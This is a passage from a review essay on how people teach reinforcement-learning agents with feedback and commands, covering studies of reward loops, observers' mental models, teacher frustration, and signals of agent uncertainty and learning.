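The teacher sees the dog turn into the garden and concludes that it still hasn't understood. An obvious response is to praise the right steps more warmly. If each praise goes up to +1.0 and the scoldings stay the same, one lap earns +3.0 instead of +1.0. Endless laps are now worth about 10.5, against 5.3 for walking to the house, so the extra praise makes the problem worse. Rewarding the dog only when it enters the house would remove the loop, but a teacher who thinks of praise as information would have to withhold it while the dog is doing the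 right thing.

In a second experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. On the last day, 24 of them still gave feedback that added up to a net reward for the loop, although many had begun to cut back on praise. The researchers had scripted all the dog's movements, so the feedback had no effect on it. Participants' judgements of the dog's ability closely followed the scripted improvement, with an average correlation of 0.93. But every participant wrongly rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback, with an average rating of 3.45 out of 5.

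Later experiments used learners that responded to feedback. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), people trained different learning algorithms and again showed a strong bias towards using feedback as communication. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that these teachers failed to get simple reward-maximising learners to follow a trail on a three-by-three grid. The learners often found loops that earned a net reward instead.

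Chuang and colleagues then studied which kind of learner people teach best. They recruited 791 people to train dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at one end. An ideal teacher would have needed 11 steps on average, whatever the dog's learning rate and discount factor. People successfully trained about half of the dogs that ignored future reward and made large updates, but less than a quarter of those with a discount factor of 0.9.

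The size of the updates also seems to matter. Some dogs ignored future reward but averaged all the feedback for an action, so each new judgement counted for less than the one before. People succeeded with only about 26% of these dogs. Teachers apparently expect a learner that acts on the last thing they said and doesn't look ahead. Of the five rules compared earlier, only Newtonian Action Advice comes close, and it learns from commands instead of critique.

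All participants could see the dog's stored values on a "brain scanner", and some could also preview how a reward would change those values. The preview slightly reduced the number of steps that successful teachers needed, but it did not raise the success rate.

### What observers think is going on inside

Feedback reveals teachers' beliefs only indirectly, so Hilpert and colleagues asked people what they believed. *Can You See How I Learn?* began with nine interviews in which people thought aloud while watching a Q-learner find its way across a frozen lake. About half of their 264 statements concerned the agent's goals, knowledge, decision making or learning mechanisms. People who watched the training in short clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched it in full.

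In the larger study, 34 people recruited online watched clips of two robots: the cleaning robot and a robot arm that had to push a box of medication across a table to where a patient could reach it. The arm used DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a method for continuous movements that calculates values with a function instead of looking them up in a table. The clips came from the early, middle and late stages of each robot's training. After each of the six clips, participants answered a question on each of the four themes, which gave 816 answers.

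The table shows the main inferences, with the number of mentions across both tasks, and compares them with what the cleaning robot actually had.

| Theme | What observers inferred | What the cleaning robot had |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Achieving outcomes, such as cleaning the dirt (276); doing the task well, for example quickly or safely (55); learning about the surroundings (13); no goals (4) | Rewards fixed by the designer |
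| Knowledge | The surroundings (89); what the task requires (86); how to do it (78); too little knowledge (43) | A value for each action in each state, and no map |
| Decision making | Based on expected outcomes (90); based on experience (65); undirected or random (49); no decisions (28) | A choice based on stored values, apart from exploration |
| Learning mechanisms | Feedback (81); exploring (59); reasoning (27); no learning (12) | An update to one value after each step |

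Many of these inferences are roughly right, since the robot did learn from feedback and by trying things out. But people also described it as calculating a path or dividing the room into quadrants, and a Q-learner does neither. One interviewee thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its rewards did not include safety. A teacher who believes this may never think to teach the agent to be careful.

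Participants' estimates of progress rose from clip to clip and closely followed the robots' actual learning curves. At first they thought the cleaning robot was learning faster, but later they rated the arm higher. They considered all four themes relevant at every stage, and more so towards the end. As with the scripted dog, people could see how well the agent was doing but were less reliable at identifying what made it improve.

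For *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert and colleagues reexamined these answers for mistaken beliefs that a signal from the agent might correct. Observers often took exploration for aimlessness or a complete lack of learning. They were partly right, because exploratory moves can be random, but the agent still learns from the results.

Observers also overlooked gradual improvement. When the robot made another mistake, one thought it had gained knowledge over several attempts and then lost it. Another attributed a success to an accidental movement. But a single failure is weak evidence of what an agent has stored, and the agent can learn from an accidental success.

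The last misreading was to think the robot had the wrong priorities. One observer saw it get stuck when furniture was in the way and concluded that avoiding furniture was clearly a main goal. But an agent may get stuck because it hasn't yet learned what lies beyond the obstacle. The article quotes examples of the misreadings but doesn't report how common each one was.

Such beliefs could easily prompt the wrong intervention. Hilpert and colleagues warn that a teacher who sees repeated failure may tell the agent to try something else. For example, a teacher who thinks the cleaning robot isn't learning may send it another way after its fifth trip. That would interrupt the learning already under way, and credit for the exit might never reach the early part of the old route.

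### What people would do if they had more than two buttons

After each clip, the same 34 people also explained how they would help the robot learn. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) organises these 204 answers into the TOSS framework, named after triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. For example, a teacher who is coaching the robot as it works (the strategy) notices that the arm keeps overshooting the box (the trigger), wants more precise movements (the objective) and tells it to slow down (the signal).

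Other people didn't want to coach. Some proposed engineering fixes, such as better sensors or a clip to grip the medication. Others wanted to redesign the task, for instance by removing some of the vases or always starting the medication in the same place. An interface that accepts only praise and blame doesn't let these teachers act on their ideas, and the feedback they give instead may not express what they want.

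Some teachers wanted to tell the robot facts, such as where the vases were, or give it a map. Hilpert and colleagues take this to mean that people assume the robot can add stated facts to an internal picture of the world. The Q-learner in the study had no such picture. If a teacher tells such an agent where the vases are and the agent then breaks one, the teacher may reasonably think that it wasn't listening.

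Silence can be deliberate too. Some participants would have held back to let the robot explore, or because it had already mastered the task. But algorithms get no information about why a teacher is silent, and when they treat critique as reward, silence can undo an earlier criticism.

### What watching cannot tell us

The four themes, the misreadings and TOSS agree with each other, but this is not independent confirmation, because the larger study, the reanalysis and the framework all rest on answers from the same 34 people. Hilpert and colleagues' method may also have shaped the answers. The participants had read a short introduction to reinforcement learning, which could explain some of the talk about feedback. They also had to say what goals they thought the robot had, which assumes that it had some. The researchers did not check whether a second person would code the answers the same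 way.

More importantly, nobody in these studies taught an agent. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design because a teacher's feedback changes the agent's behaviour, which makes it hard to separate what people understand from the effects of their teaching. But people who have given no feedback can't tell us how they think the agent used it, which is what transparency of feedback use is about.

Watching is also easier than teaching. The video of the cleaning robot covered 10,000 attempts in 94 seconds, using versions of the agent saved every 500 attempts. A real teacher would have to sit through far more failures, and might give up on a strategy that sounded sensible in a questionnaire. People can easily say they would give the robot a map, but researchers have to let them teach it to find out what they do when it can't use the map.

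### Asking for intentions during teaching

In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) asked people about their intentions as they taught. The 150 participants taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle like Sudoku, with tokens that differed in colour, shape and size. In each of up to 25 rounds, the participant showed the robot three tokens and wrote, in at most ten words, what they wanted to teach. The robot learned only from the tokens. For instance, if all three were blue, it learned the concept "blue".

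A language model compared the written intention with what the robot had learned, and the software used the result to calculate a mismatch score:

S = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned)

A score of 0 means the robot learned only what the teacher intended, and 1 means it learned nothing the teacher intended. For example, someone who means to teach "large" but shows three small tokens gets a 1 when the robot learns "small". The score is also 1 if the robot learns nothing at all. The software averages the scores over all rounds so far and bases its feedback on that average.

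The formula ignores concepts that the teacher intended but the robot did not learn. In one of the article's examples, the teacher intends to teach different shapes and different colours, but the robot learns only different colours. Richter and colleagues give this a score of 0.5. By their formula, though, the score is 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match, because the only concept learned was intended. To get 0.5, they would have to divide by the number of concepts intended. A designer who wants to detect partly learned lessons should count both the concepts learned and the concepts intended.

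The 50 people who received feedback based on this score taught an average of 10.52 concepts out of 13. A second group, which was told only whether they had taught the robot something in the last round, averaged 9.54, and a group with neither kind of feedback averaged 8.88. The first group's advantage over the group without feedback is fairly clear (p = 0.003). Its advantage over the second group was barely significant in a one-sided test and would not have been significant in a two-sided one.

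Participants' own ratings don't support Richter and colleagues' conclusion that the feedback also improved understanding. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, people who received the mismatch feedback gave an average rating of 2.06 out of 5, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. They were also less sure how the software calculated their feedback than people who received the simpler kind. According to the researchers, people taught better because the score didn't indicate success when the robot had learned something the teacher didn't intend, so teachers were less likely to continue with a method that had worked by accident.

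All three groups had to write down their intentions, so the experiment doesn't show whether this helps or hinders teaching. The written intentions are useful to someone building a teachable agent even without a score. If a log contains only three small tokens, the builder can see what the robot learned, but needs the teacher's note that the tokens were meant to be large to see that something went wrong.

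## Find out where the frustration comes from

Teachers who find an agent frustrating may stop teaching it. Krening gives this as a main reason for testing agents on people as well as on simulated teachers, which don't get frustrated. Krening, Karen Feigh and later colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran four experiments in which people without machine-learning training taught agents and rated the experience. Some of these people said they couldn't tell what the agent did with their feedback. The experiments offer less support than they seem to for the conclusion that this is what frustrated them.

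### Critique compared with commands

The first was the 2018 experiment in Radiation World, in which 24 people aged 18 to 62 each trained a policy-shaping agent by critique and a Newtonian Action Advice agent by commands. Both agents used the same version of Q-learning, which also tracks how uncertain each value is. Half of the participants started with one agent and half with the other. They could practise first, and then trained the agent for as many attempts as they liked, stopping when it did what they wanted or they gave up.

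Participants rated each agent from 0 to 10 on five scales after training it, and the advice agent did better on all five. The p-values below come from Krening's paired tests. The standardised difference is the average gap between a person's two ratings, divided by how much that gap varied from person to person. It is calculated from the p-value, assuming two-sided tests on all 24 participants.

| Rating | p-value | Standardised difference |
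|---|---|---|
| Immediacy | 0.000002 | 1.3 |
| Transparency | 0.00001 | 1.1 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| Frustration | 0.005 | 0.6 |
| Perceived performance | 0.035 | 0.5 |

The agents differed most in how promptly they seemed to respond and how clearly they seemed to use what people told them. The gap in frustration was only about half as large, so frustration probably depended on other things as well.

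The advice agent also earned more reward, took fewer steps per attempt and needed less training time. The number of remarks people made did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.26). Krening calls the numbers statistically equal and concludes that both agents took the same effort to teach. But a non-significant difference among 24 people does not show that the numbers are equal, and a command that persists for several steps guides more of the agent's actions than a single "bad".

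### What people complained about

Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, and *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) sorts their explanations for frustration into powerlessness, lack of transparency and limits on what they could say. One participant "felt powerless to direct future actions" of the critique agent, especially when it was about to jump into the radioactive pit. Someone who can only criticise has to wait for the agent to jump before saying "bad". Another commented, "I did not understand how the critique would use my inputs." A third wanted to help the agent with more complex advice.

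Krening also summarises a companion article, *Interaction Algorithm Effect on Human Experience with Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which analyses the comments more fully and adds another cause of frustration, whether the agent acted on an instruction immediately. Participants did not mention training time or reward, and Krening concludes that designers cannot improve the experience just by optimising those measures. That is probably right, but poor performance may still have frustrated participants. People complain that the agent jumped into the pit rather than that its cumulative reward was low, and in this game an agent earns a low reward by jumping into the pit.

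When participants in 2018 explained how intelligent an agent seemed, they mentioned whether it followed their instructions, how quickly it learned and how much input it needed. They cited obedience mainly as a sign of intelligence, and not understanding the agent as a source of frustration.

The comments fit the idea that opacity frustrates teachers, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the two agents differed in too many ways:

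- The advice agent carried out each command at once, while the critique agent only became less likely to repeat a step.
- The advice agent had to recognise four words. The critique agent accepted free remarks such as "You're wasting time", so its software had more chances to get the teacher wrong.
- The advice agent did the task better.

Any of these differences could have both raised frustration and lowered the transparency rating. Georgia Tech's news article about the work, *How Will People Teach Robots in the Future?* (2018), reports that people leaned towards action advice because they could see the agent adjusting in real time. This could be a preference for transparency, but it could equally be a preference for obedience, since the agent was adjusting by doing what they had said.

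### Four responses to the same command

The next experiment removed most of these differences by using commands throughout. *Effect of Interaction Design on the Human Experience with Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) compared four variants of one advice agent that differed only in how they responded. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) tested the same four variants in a harder game but changed some details, which matters when the results disagree.

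| Variant | 2019 experiment | 2021 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Follows each command for five steps | Follows each command for five steps, unless the teacher gives a new one |
| Single-step | Follows each command for one step | Follows each command for one step |
| Probabilistic | Decides by chance whether to follow the command, over five steps | Follows the command with a probability of 60% |
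| Delayed | Waits two seconds, then follows the command for five steps | Stands still for two seconds, then follows the command for one step |

In the 2019 experiment, another 24 people with no machine-learning experience trained all four agents by saying "left", "right", "up" or "down" while they could see the whole map. Feigh and Krening report that the persistent agent was the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most. The delayed agent also had the lowest ratings for immediacy, transparency and intelligence. The persistent agent earned more reward than the probabilistic and delayed agents, in less time and with less input. According to the slides, people perform worse with the variant they like least, but the poor performance may be what makes them dislike it.

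The delayed agent frustrated people more than the probabilistic agent did, even though it followed every command and the probabilistic agent ignored some. This suggests that disobedience is not the only thing that frustrates teachers.

But a late response can look like disobedience. Suppose the agent takes two steps per second and keeps moving during the delay. The teacher says "down" at the entrance to a corridor, but the agent moves four more squares before it turns down, hits a wall, and pushes against it for five steps. The teacher sees the agent ignore the command and then do something foolish, although the software records that it obeyed.

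The short sessions also limit what the ratings can mean. A participant typically spent about four minutes on each agent, over two to ten attempts. In that time people can find out whether an agent does as they say, but they have little chance to see what it has learned.

### The same agents in a half-hidden maze

In Radiation World the teacher can see everything and usually knows the best route. Srivastava and colleagues wanted a task in which the teacher has to work things out too, so they built a Minecraft maze where the agent had to find another character near the far end. Participants saw an overhead map with part of the maze hidden, beside the agent's own view. They gave commands with the arrow keys, so speech recognition played no part. In one experiment, with 24 people, the maze had no hazards. In the other, with 30 people, it contained water, and an agent that entered the water failed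 the attempt and lost reward. Everyone trained all four agents, and the researchers varied the order between participants.

Srivastava and colleagues tested each rating with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the four agents with the remaining variation in the ratings. The result, F, is around 1 if the agents are really alike. For frustration, F was 27.6 in the maze without water and 9.3 in the maze with water. For transparency, it was 22.3 and 9.3. For the other three ratings, F was between 9.6 and 26.7. All ten p-values were below 0.00002.

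Such a test shows only that the four agents did not all score the same. The probabilistic agent accounts for much of the difference, because participants found it by far the most frustrating and gave it low scores on everything else. If the other three had tied exactly, the published sums of squares would put the probabilistic agent's frustration score roughly five points above theirs on the ten-point scale without water, and roughly three points above with it.

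An agent that follows 60% of commands follows three in a row only about 22% of the time (0.6³), ignoring the times its own choice happens to match the teacher's. A teacher who needs three correct turns to get round a corner will usually fail on the first try, and giving better commands won't improve the odds.

People still kept talking to this agent. In the maze without water, participants gave fewer commands to agents they met in the second half of the session, except the probabilistic one. (The published F for this order effect is 0.25, which must be a misprint, because the sums of squares in the same table give about 9.) Srivastava and colleagues take the general decline as a sign of fatigue or lost interest, and suggest that unreliable behaviour kept people engaged. A builder who measured engagement by counting commands would therefore have judged the most frustrating agent a success.

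### The reversal on delay

The delayed agent was the worst of the four in 2019, but in the mazes its ratings were close to those of the persistent and single-step agents. In the maze with water it caused the least frustration, even though it took much longer to train than it had without water and performed worse than the single-step agent. This supports Krening's point that the usual measures of learning do not predict how people feel about an agent.

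Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a teacher who sees only part of the maze appreciates having two seconds to decide what comes next. They also suggest that people may expect a more intelligent agent to take a moment. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments differ in several other ways that could have caused the reversal.

In the mazes, the agent stood still while it waited. Stopping when the teacher pressed a key showed the teacher that the agent had received something, and it meant that the agent later carried out the command on the square where the teacher gave it. The command lasted for only one step, so a badly timed one did little harm. In 2019, a badly timed command lasted for five steps. People gave those commands by voice, so transcription may have made the wait longer than two seconds.

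The effect of delay is fairly easy to isolate within each experiment. The wait was the only difference between the delayed and persistent agents in 2019, and between the delayed and single-step agents in the mazes. But nobody has varied the visibility of the map while keeping everything else fixed. Until someone does, it is equally reasonable to guess that delay is fine when the teacher can't see everything or that it is fine when the agent visibly stops.

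Comparisons with the persistent agent in the mazes need more caution. Srivastava and colleagues say all four agents selected actions in the same way. But they also say the persistent agent used Newtonian Action Advice. They describe a second algorithm, Feedback Arbitration, which chooses between queued commands, random exploration and what a neural network has learned. If only the persistent agent stored commands for later attempts, it differed from the others in what it remembered as well as in how long it followed a command.

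### What people gave as reasons

At the end of the session, participants ranked the four agents by intelligence and by how easy they were to train, and then explained their rankings. Srivastava and colleagues sorted the explanations by the features people mentioned. The table shows the percentage of participants who mentioned each main feature.

| Feature mentioned | Frustration, no water | Frustration, water | Intelligence, no water | Intelligence, water |
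|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 67 | 50 | 67 | 47 |
| Immediacy | 33 | 47 | 38 | 30 |
| Randomness | 33 | 27 | 33 | 40 |
| Transparency | 33 | 23 | 43 | 7 |
| Needing less instruction | 29 | 13 | 24 | 27 |
| Effort | 24 | 7 | 14 | 0 |

People mentioned compliance more often than any other factor in every column of the table. In both mazes, twice as many people mentioned it as mentioned transparency when they explained their frustration. In 2018, people cited compliance mainly to explain how intelligent an agent seemed. In this study it was also the top reason for frustration, perhaps because one of the four agents now openly disregarded commands.

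The percentages look more exact than they are. Those for the maze without water fit 21 respondents rather than 24, so the 33% who complained about transparency were seven people. In the maze with water, 23% of 30 respondents is also seven. The percentage is lower there only because the group was larger.

Participants explained why they had ranked the agents as they did, but nobody asked them directly what had frustrated them. The figures are counts of mentions, so praise for an agent that obeyed and a complaint about one that didn't may well have been counted in the same row.

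One incident can belong in several rows. If the teacher presses the left arrow and the agent goes straight on, one participant might write that it didn't listen, another that it was too slow, another that it moved at random, and another that they couldn't tell what it was doing. The researchers would file these under compliance, immediacy, randomness and transparency, although all four people saw the same thing. Srivastava and colleagues don't report how far two coders would have agreed.

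### Opacity or disobedience?

Suppose the agent that went straight on had displayed the caption "Left arrow received; continuing ahead because the agent rates that step higher." If people are frustrated because they can't tell how the agent used their input, the caption should help a good deal, since they would no longer wonder whether the key press got lost. It shouldn't help much if the disobedience itself frustrates them, because the agent still hasn't gone left.

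None of the four experiments included anything like this caption. The researchers varied how the agent behaved and asked people how transparent it seemed, but they never changed transparency independently. Since each person tried all the agents and the order varied, the experiments do show that certain design choices affect frustration. They don't show why, because an agent that ignores commands at random is at once less obedient, harder to control, slower to do what the teacher wants and harder to understand.

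Feigh and Krening also conflate transparency with compliance and immediacy in the advice they draw from their results. Their list of design considerations has a separate entry for each, but under transparency they recommend that the agent comply with instructions immediately.

Descriptions of the same work use "transparency" to mean different things. Krening's scale rated how clearly the agent used feedback. The slides define the rating as how well participants felt they understood what the agent was doing, but when discussing the causes of frustration, they use transparency to mean whether the person understands why the agent made its choices. Srivastava and colleagues, like Krening, use it to mean clarity about how the agent used the teacher's advice.

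A teacher can see that an agent steps left on command and still not know why it turns right when it acts on its own. High transparency ratings for an obedient agent therefore don't show that people knew what it had learned. A teacher could also know that an agent follows 60% of commands and be no happier for knowing it.

The experiments do weigh against either explanation on its own. The delayed agent of 2019 obeyed every command and was still the most frustrating, so disobedience cannot be the whole story unless people mistook lateness for it. In the mazes, the persistent agent had the highest transparency ratings, but with water present the delayed agent was less frustrating. So the clearest agent was not the least annoying one. (The published tests cover only whether all four agents tied, so the gap between these two could be chance.)

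The 2018 critique agent is harder to classify. Strictly speaking, it could not disobey, because a critique is not a command. But many people use critique to steer the agent, and someone who says "bad" and then sees it repeat the same step will feel ignored, even if the algorithm used the feedback.

The two explanations could also be parts of one process. A teacher has little reason to wonder whether an agent is using the feedback until it disobeys. Opacity then makes the disobedience more frustrating, because the teacher doesn't know whether to repeat the command, rephrase it or give up. If so, an opaque agent would cause little frustration as long as it obeyed, and a disobedient agent would cause less if it explained its actions. The results are consistent with this account, but none of them tests it.

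To separate the causes of frustration, an experiment would need agents that behave identically and differ only in what they show the teacher. *Designing for the Human in the Loop* (Renner, 2020), a dissertation based on four studies of people using interactive machine learning, treats transparency and control separately. The experiments with advice agents would have benefited from the same distinction.

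Feigh and Krening expect agents that follow instructions reliably to increase trust. That is likely, but we can learn little about trust from these findings because participants never rated how much they trusted an agent. An agent can also be pleasant to teach without deserving trust, for example if it carries out every command but learns nothing from them.

### How the agent should respond

The results are most useful to a designer who has to decide what the agent does in the moments after the teacher speaks.

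The best-supported advice is for the agent to follow a command every time. In two mazes, 54 people rated the probabilistic agent poorly on every measure, and Feigh and Krening had already found it inferior to the persistent agent when commands were spoken. An agent that needs to try random actions should do so where the teacher has given no instruction, as Newtonian Action Advice does. If it explores straight after a command, the teacher will see that as a refusal.

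Responding promptly is safer when the teacher can see the whole task. When the teacher can't, Srivastava and colleagues recommend a short delay. The evidence comes from an agent that stopped and waited, so a designer who adds a delay should make the agent stop too. An agent that carried on with its own plans for two seconds would be a different design, and possibly the one that people disliked in 2019.

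How long an agent should keep following a command depends on the task. The persistent agent had the highest transparency ratings in every experiment that compared it with the other variants, and it needed the fewest commands where there were hazards. But in the maze without water, people gave it more commands than they gave the single-step and delayed agents. Srivastava and colleagues think people may have been interrupting it mid-run to change its direction. Following a command for five steps suits a long corridor better than a series of corners. Whatever number of steps the designer picks, a new command should take effect at once. Feigh and Krening say the experience also improves when people can correct mistakes or teach a different way of doing the task.

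If the agent learns from critique, the teacher should also be able to give commands. Feigh and Krening recommend instructions about the future over judgements of the past, because people then feel more in control. That recommendation rests on the 2018 comparison, with all its differences, but following it would have addressed two of the complaints. The participant who saw the pit coming could have said "left", and the one who wanted to say more could have done so. People should also be able to see the effect of their critique. An agent that avoids a criticised step on its next visit would resemble the learners that people taught most successfully in the experiment with virtual dogs on a row of tiles.

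An agent ought to refuse some commands, such as one that would send it into the water. But the refusals in these experiments were random and came without a reason, which is about the worst way to refuse. If an agent always stopped at the water's edge, most teachers would probably work out the rule after seeing it stop twice.

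## Show the teacher what the agent has learned

An agent that obeys every command may have learned nothing from them, and a teacher who can only watch has to wait until the same situation comes up again to find out. Designers can shorten the wait by having the agent reveal some of its internal state while it learns. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways of doing this in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*. Implicit communication is a by-product of the teaching method. For example, a robot arm that stops to ask for help with a chair leg also reveals that it hasn't learned where the leg goes. Explicit communication is a signal the designer adds for the teacher, such as a screen that highlights the places the arm has learned to reach.

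Habibian and colleagues conclude that such communication can improve teaching and increase trust. The experiments on individual signals only partly support this. Most signals changed how people taught but did not always improve their teaching.

### Signals of uncertainty

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) drew on research into early child development to propose gesture, gaze and hesitation as signals that people would understand intuitively. In a dissertation with the same title, Thomaz (2006) tested gaze on Sophie, the virtual robot that learned to bake a cake.

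By this time people could guide Sophie as well as praise or blame it. Right-clicking an object directed Sophie's attention to it and, unlike the clicks in the original experiment, affected what Sophie did. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a later article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that with guidance Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task. But guidance has to come before the action, and people could not see when Sophie needed it.

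In the gaze version, Sophie looked at the objects it might use before it chose an action. If it was facing the shelf and could pick up either the tray or the bowl, it looked at both. Longer looking indicated more uncertainty, and it also gave the teacher more time to step in. Thomaz measured uncertainty by the number of actions Sophie was choosing between. People who saw the gaze gave less guidance than others when Sophie had three or fewer options, and more when it had three or more. (Exactly three options counted as both.)

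So gaze led people to give guidance when Sophie could use it. Whether Sophie also learned faster is unclear, because later papers describe the same work differently. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) reports that gaze made guidance less redundant but did not improve learning any further. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that gaze sped up learning. Thomaz's table covers only the timing of people's guidance, so the first, more cautious account seems safer.

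People can also respond to an agent's hesitation with feedback that it can't use. In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, 23 people taught iCub, a humanoid robot, to point at balls in a particular order. They could give feedback from −100 to +100 at any moment with a joystick. In one session the robot only pointed, while in the other it looked at a ball before pointing at it and, when uncertain, first moved its hand about in mid-air as if thinking.

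When the robot only pointed, people's feedback began on average halfway through the movement. When it looked first, their feedback began while it was still only looking. But people also gave feedback while the hand was hovering, and this was slightly negative if the robot went on to choose the right ball and more negative if it chose a wrong one. The researchers suspect that people saw that the robot needed help and wanted to tell it something. The joystick could express only approval or disapproval. A learning algorithm that applied this disapproval to the robot's next choice would sometimes penalize a correct choice.

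Li and colleagues displayed uncertainty as a bar graph above the board of a Tetris agent that learned through TAMER. Before the agent placed each piece, the software searched all the boards on which the agent had already received feedback for the three most similar to the current one:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁ is the distance to the most similar board, measured across the agent's 46 features, and d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the next two. If the distances are 10, 20 and 40, the bar stands at 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. If the teacher then presses a feedback button, the current board joins the collection at a distance of zero. The three smallest distances become 0, 10 and 20, and the bar drops to 6.

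The bar drops by the same amount whether the teacher presses "good" or "bad", and whether or not the judgement is right. The formula measures how much feedback the agent has received on similar boards, not how well it can predict the teacher's judgement of this one. Li and colleagues chose this formula because they expected it to attract as much feedback as possible.

Another group saw a similar graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and a third group saw no graph. People took part online and could train their agents as often as they liked for seven days. The table covers the 51 people whose data Li and colleagues analysed. The three rows on training show each group's figure as a multiple of the figure for the group without a graph.

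| | No graph | Uncertainty graph | Graph of lines cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Time spent training | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Pieces placed during training | 1 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Feedback given | 1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Lines per game, trained agent | 927 | 645 | 1,242 |

Both graphs kept people involved for longer. Going by these figures, people who saw the uncertainty graph gave about 1.4 times as much feedback per piece as people who saw no graph. Those who saw the graph of lines cleared gave only about 0.3 times as much, so they must have spent much of their time watching the agent play.

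The agents that received the most feedback cleared the fewest lines. Li and colleagues see this as an example of "you get what you measure", because people who saw the agent's uncertainty worked to reduce it and people who saw its score worked to raise it. However, neither group's agents differed significantly from those of the group without a graph (p = 0.24 for uncertainty and 0.27 for lines cleared). The experiment shows that a display changes how much people teach but only suggests that it changes how well the agent learns.

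Li and colleagues also ran a simulation to check whether the uncertainty graph could have distracted people. They took the feedback from people who had seen no graph and added random praise or blame to some of the pieces those people had not responded to. When they did this for 25% of such pieces, the retrained agents came very close to the uncertainty group's agents in average uncertainty and lines cleared. After the first 400 pieces, however, a rate of 50% matched the group's uncertainty better. People who pressed buttons just to lower the bar on the graph could therefore have produced the poor result, although the simulation can't show that they did.

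### Signals of what the agent would do

An agent can be certain and wrong, so it helps to show the teacher what the agent would do as well as how sure it is. Huang and colleagues tried this with a learner that sorts objects into three bins. The teacher picks up an object, the learner indicates which bin it expects the teacher to choose, and the teacher then puts the object in the correct bin.

The learner keeps a probability b(θ) for each possible sorting rule θ and updates it after every demonstration:

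b′(θ) ∝ p(a | s, θ) b(θ)

The term p(a | s, θ) is the probability that a teacher who follows rule θ would put object s in bin a. To make a prediction, the learner takes the probability of each bin under every rule, weights it by the probability of the rule, and adds up the results for each bin. It then moves towards the bin with the highest total. The higher the total, the faster it moves, so slow movement indicates low confidence.

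Suppose the learner considers only two rules. It gives "nearest bin" a probability of 0.9 and "bin of the same shape" a probability of 0.1. Under each rule, the bin it picks has a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two has 0.05. The teacher picks up a round object that lies nearest to bin 1 but belongs in bin 3, the round one. The learner's total probability for bin 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815, so it heads for the wrong bin at about 82% of full speed.

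The teacher then puts the object in bin 3, which raises the probability of the shape rule from 0.1 to 0.67. The next time a similar object appears, the learner moves toward the correct bin, but at only about 62% of full speed. The teacher can compare the two predictions to see roughly what the demonstration changed.

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions with 87 people online. The objects lay in two rings around the bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring in the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught the task first without predictions and then with them. Depending on the group, the learner had no initial preference between rules, strongly favoured the nearest bin, or could not perceive shape and so could never learn the rule for the outer ring.

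With the learner that favoured the nearest bin, seeing predictions led people to demonstrate more objects from the outer ring, and the learner sorted better as a result. The learner without a preference performed no better, but people judged more accurately how well it had learned each rule. With the learner that couldn't perceive shape, people also judged its performance on the outer ring more accurately. However, they used more demonstrations because they kept trying to teach it the shape rule, and its performance got worse.

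Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone saw the predictions second, but it can't easily explain why performance improved with only one kind of learner. People taught about as well when the learner moved at a constant speed as when its speed varied, although at a constant speed they tended to overestimate how well it had learned the rule for the outer ring.

Predictions were harder to read on a real robot. Huang and colleagues had 17 students teach PR2, a two-armed research robot, to sort objects into bins. The robot turned its head towards the bin it expected them to choose. The researchers didn't explain the gaze, to see whether people would understand it unaided. Nine students realised it was related to the sorting rule. The others thought the robot was watching where the object came from, or acknowledging the demonstration, because it seemed to nod when it looked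 at the bin directly in front of it. The gaze helped PR2 learn from the nine who understood it, but not from the other eight. Hardly anyone noticed that the head moved at different speeds.

The confusion is understandable, because a robot's gaze means different things on different robots. Sophie looked at objects it might use, iCub looked at the ball it was about to point to, and PR2 looked at the bin where it expected the teacher to put something. Explaining the gaze in a sentence before the lesson would probably help, and Huang and colleagues suggest testing this.

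A robot's questions can also reveal what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues describe a robot arm that shows the teacher two ways of moving a chair leg and asks which is better. If both movements pick up the leg but carry it to different places, the teacher can infer that the arm has learned to grasp the leg but not where to put it. The wearer of an exoskeleton that searches for a comfortable gait can feel each option. The teacher can rely on such inferences only if the software chooses its questions to reflect what it has learned, since randomly chosen questions would suggest gaps at random. But according to Huang and colleagues, a robot that takes the lead by asking questions deprives teachers of control, which can frustrate them and make them lose interest.

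### Signals that learning is under way

In the sessions with gaze and hesitation, iCub's facial expression also depended on whether the temporal-difference error was positive, negative or neutral. A pleased expression meant the last action had turned out better than expected. Participants rated this version as more capable of feeling pleasure and joy than the version that only pointed. They also found it more lifelike, more humanlike and somewhat more likeable.

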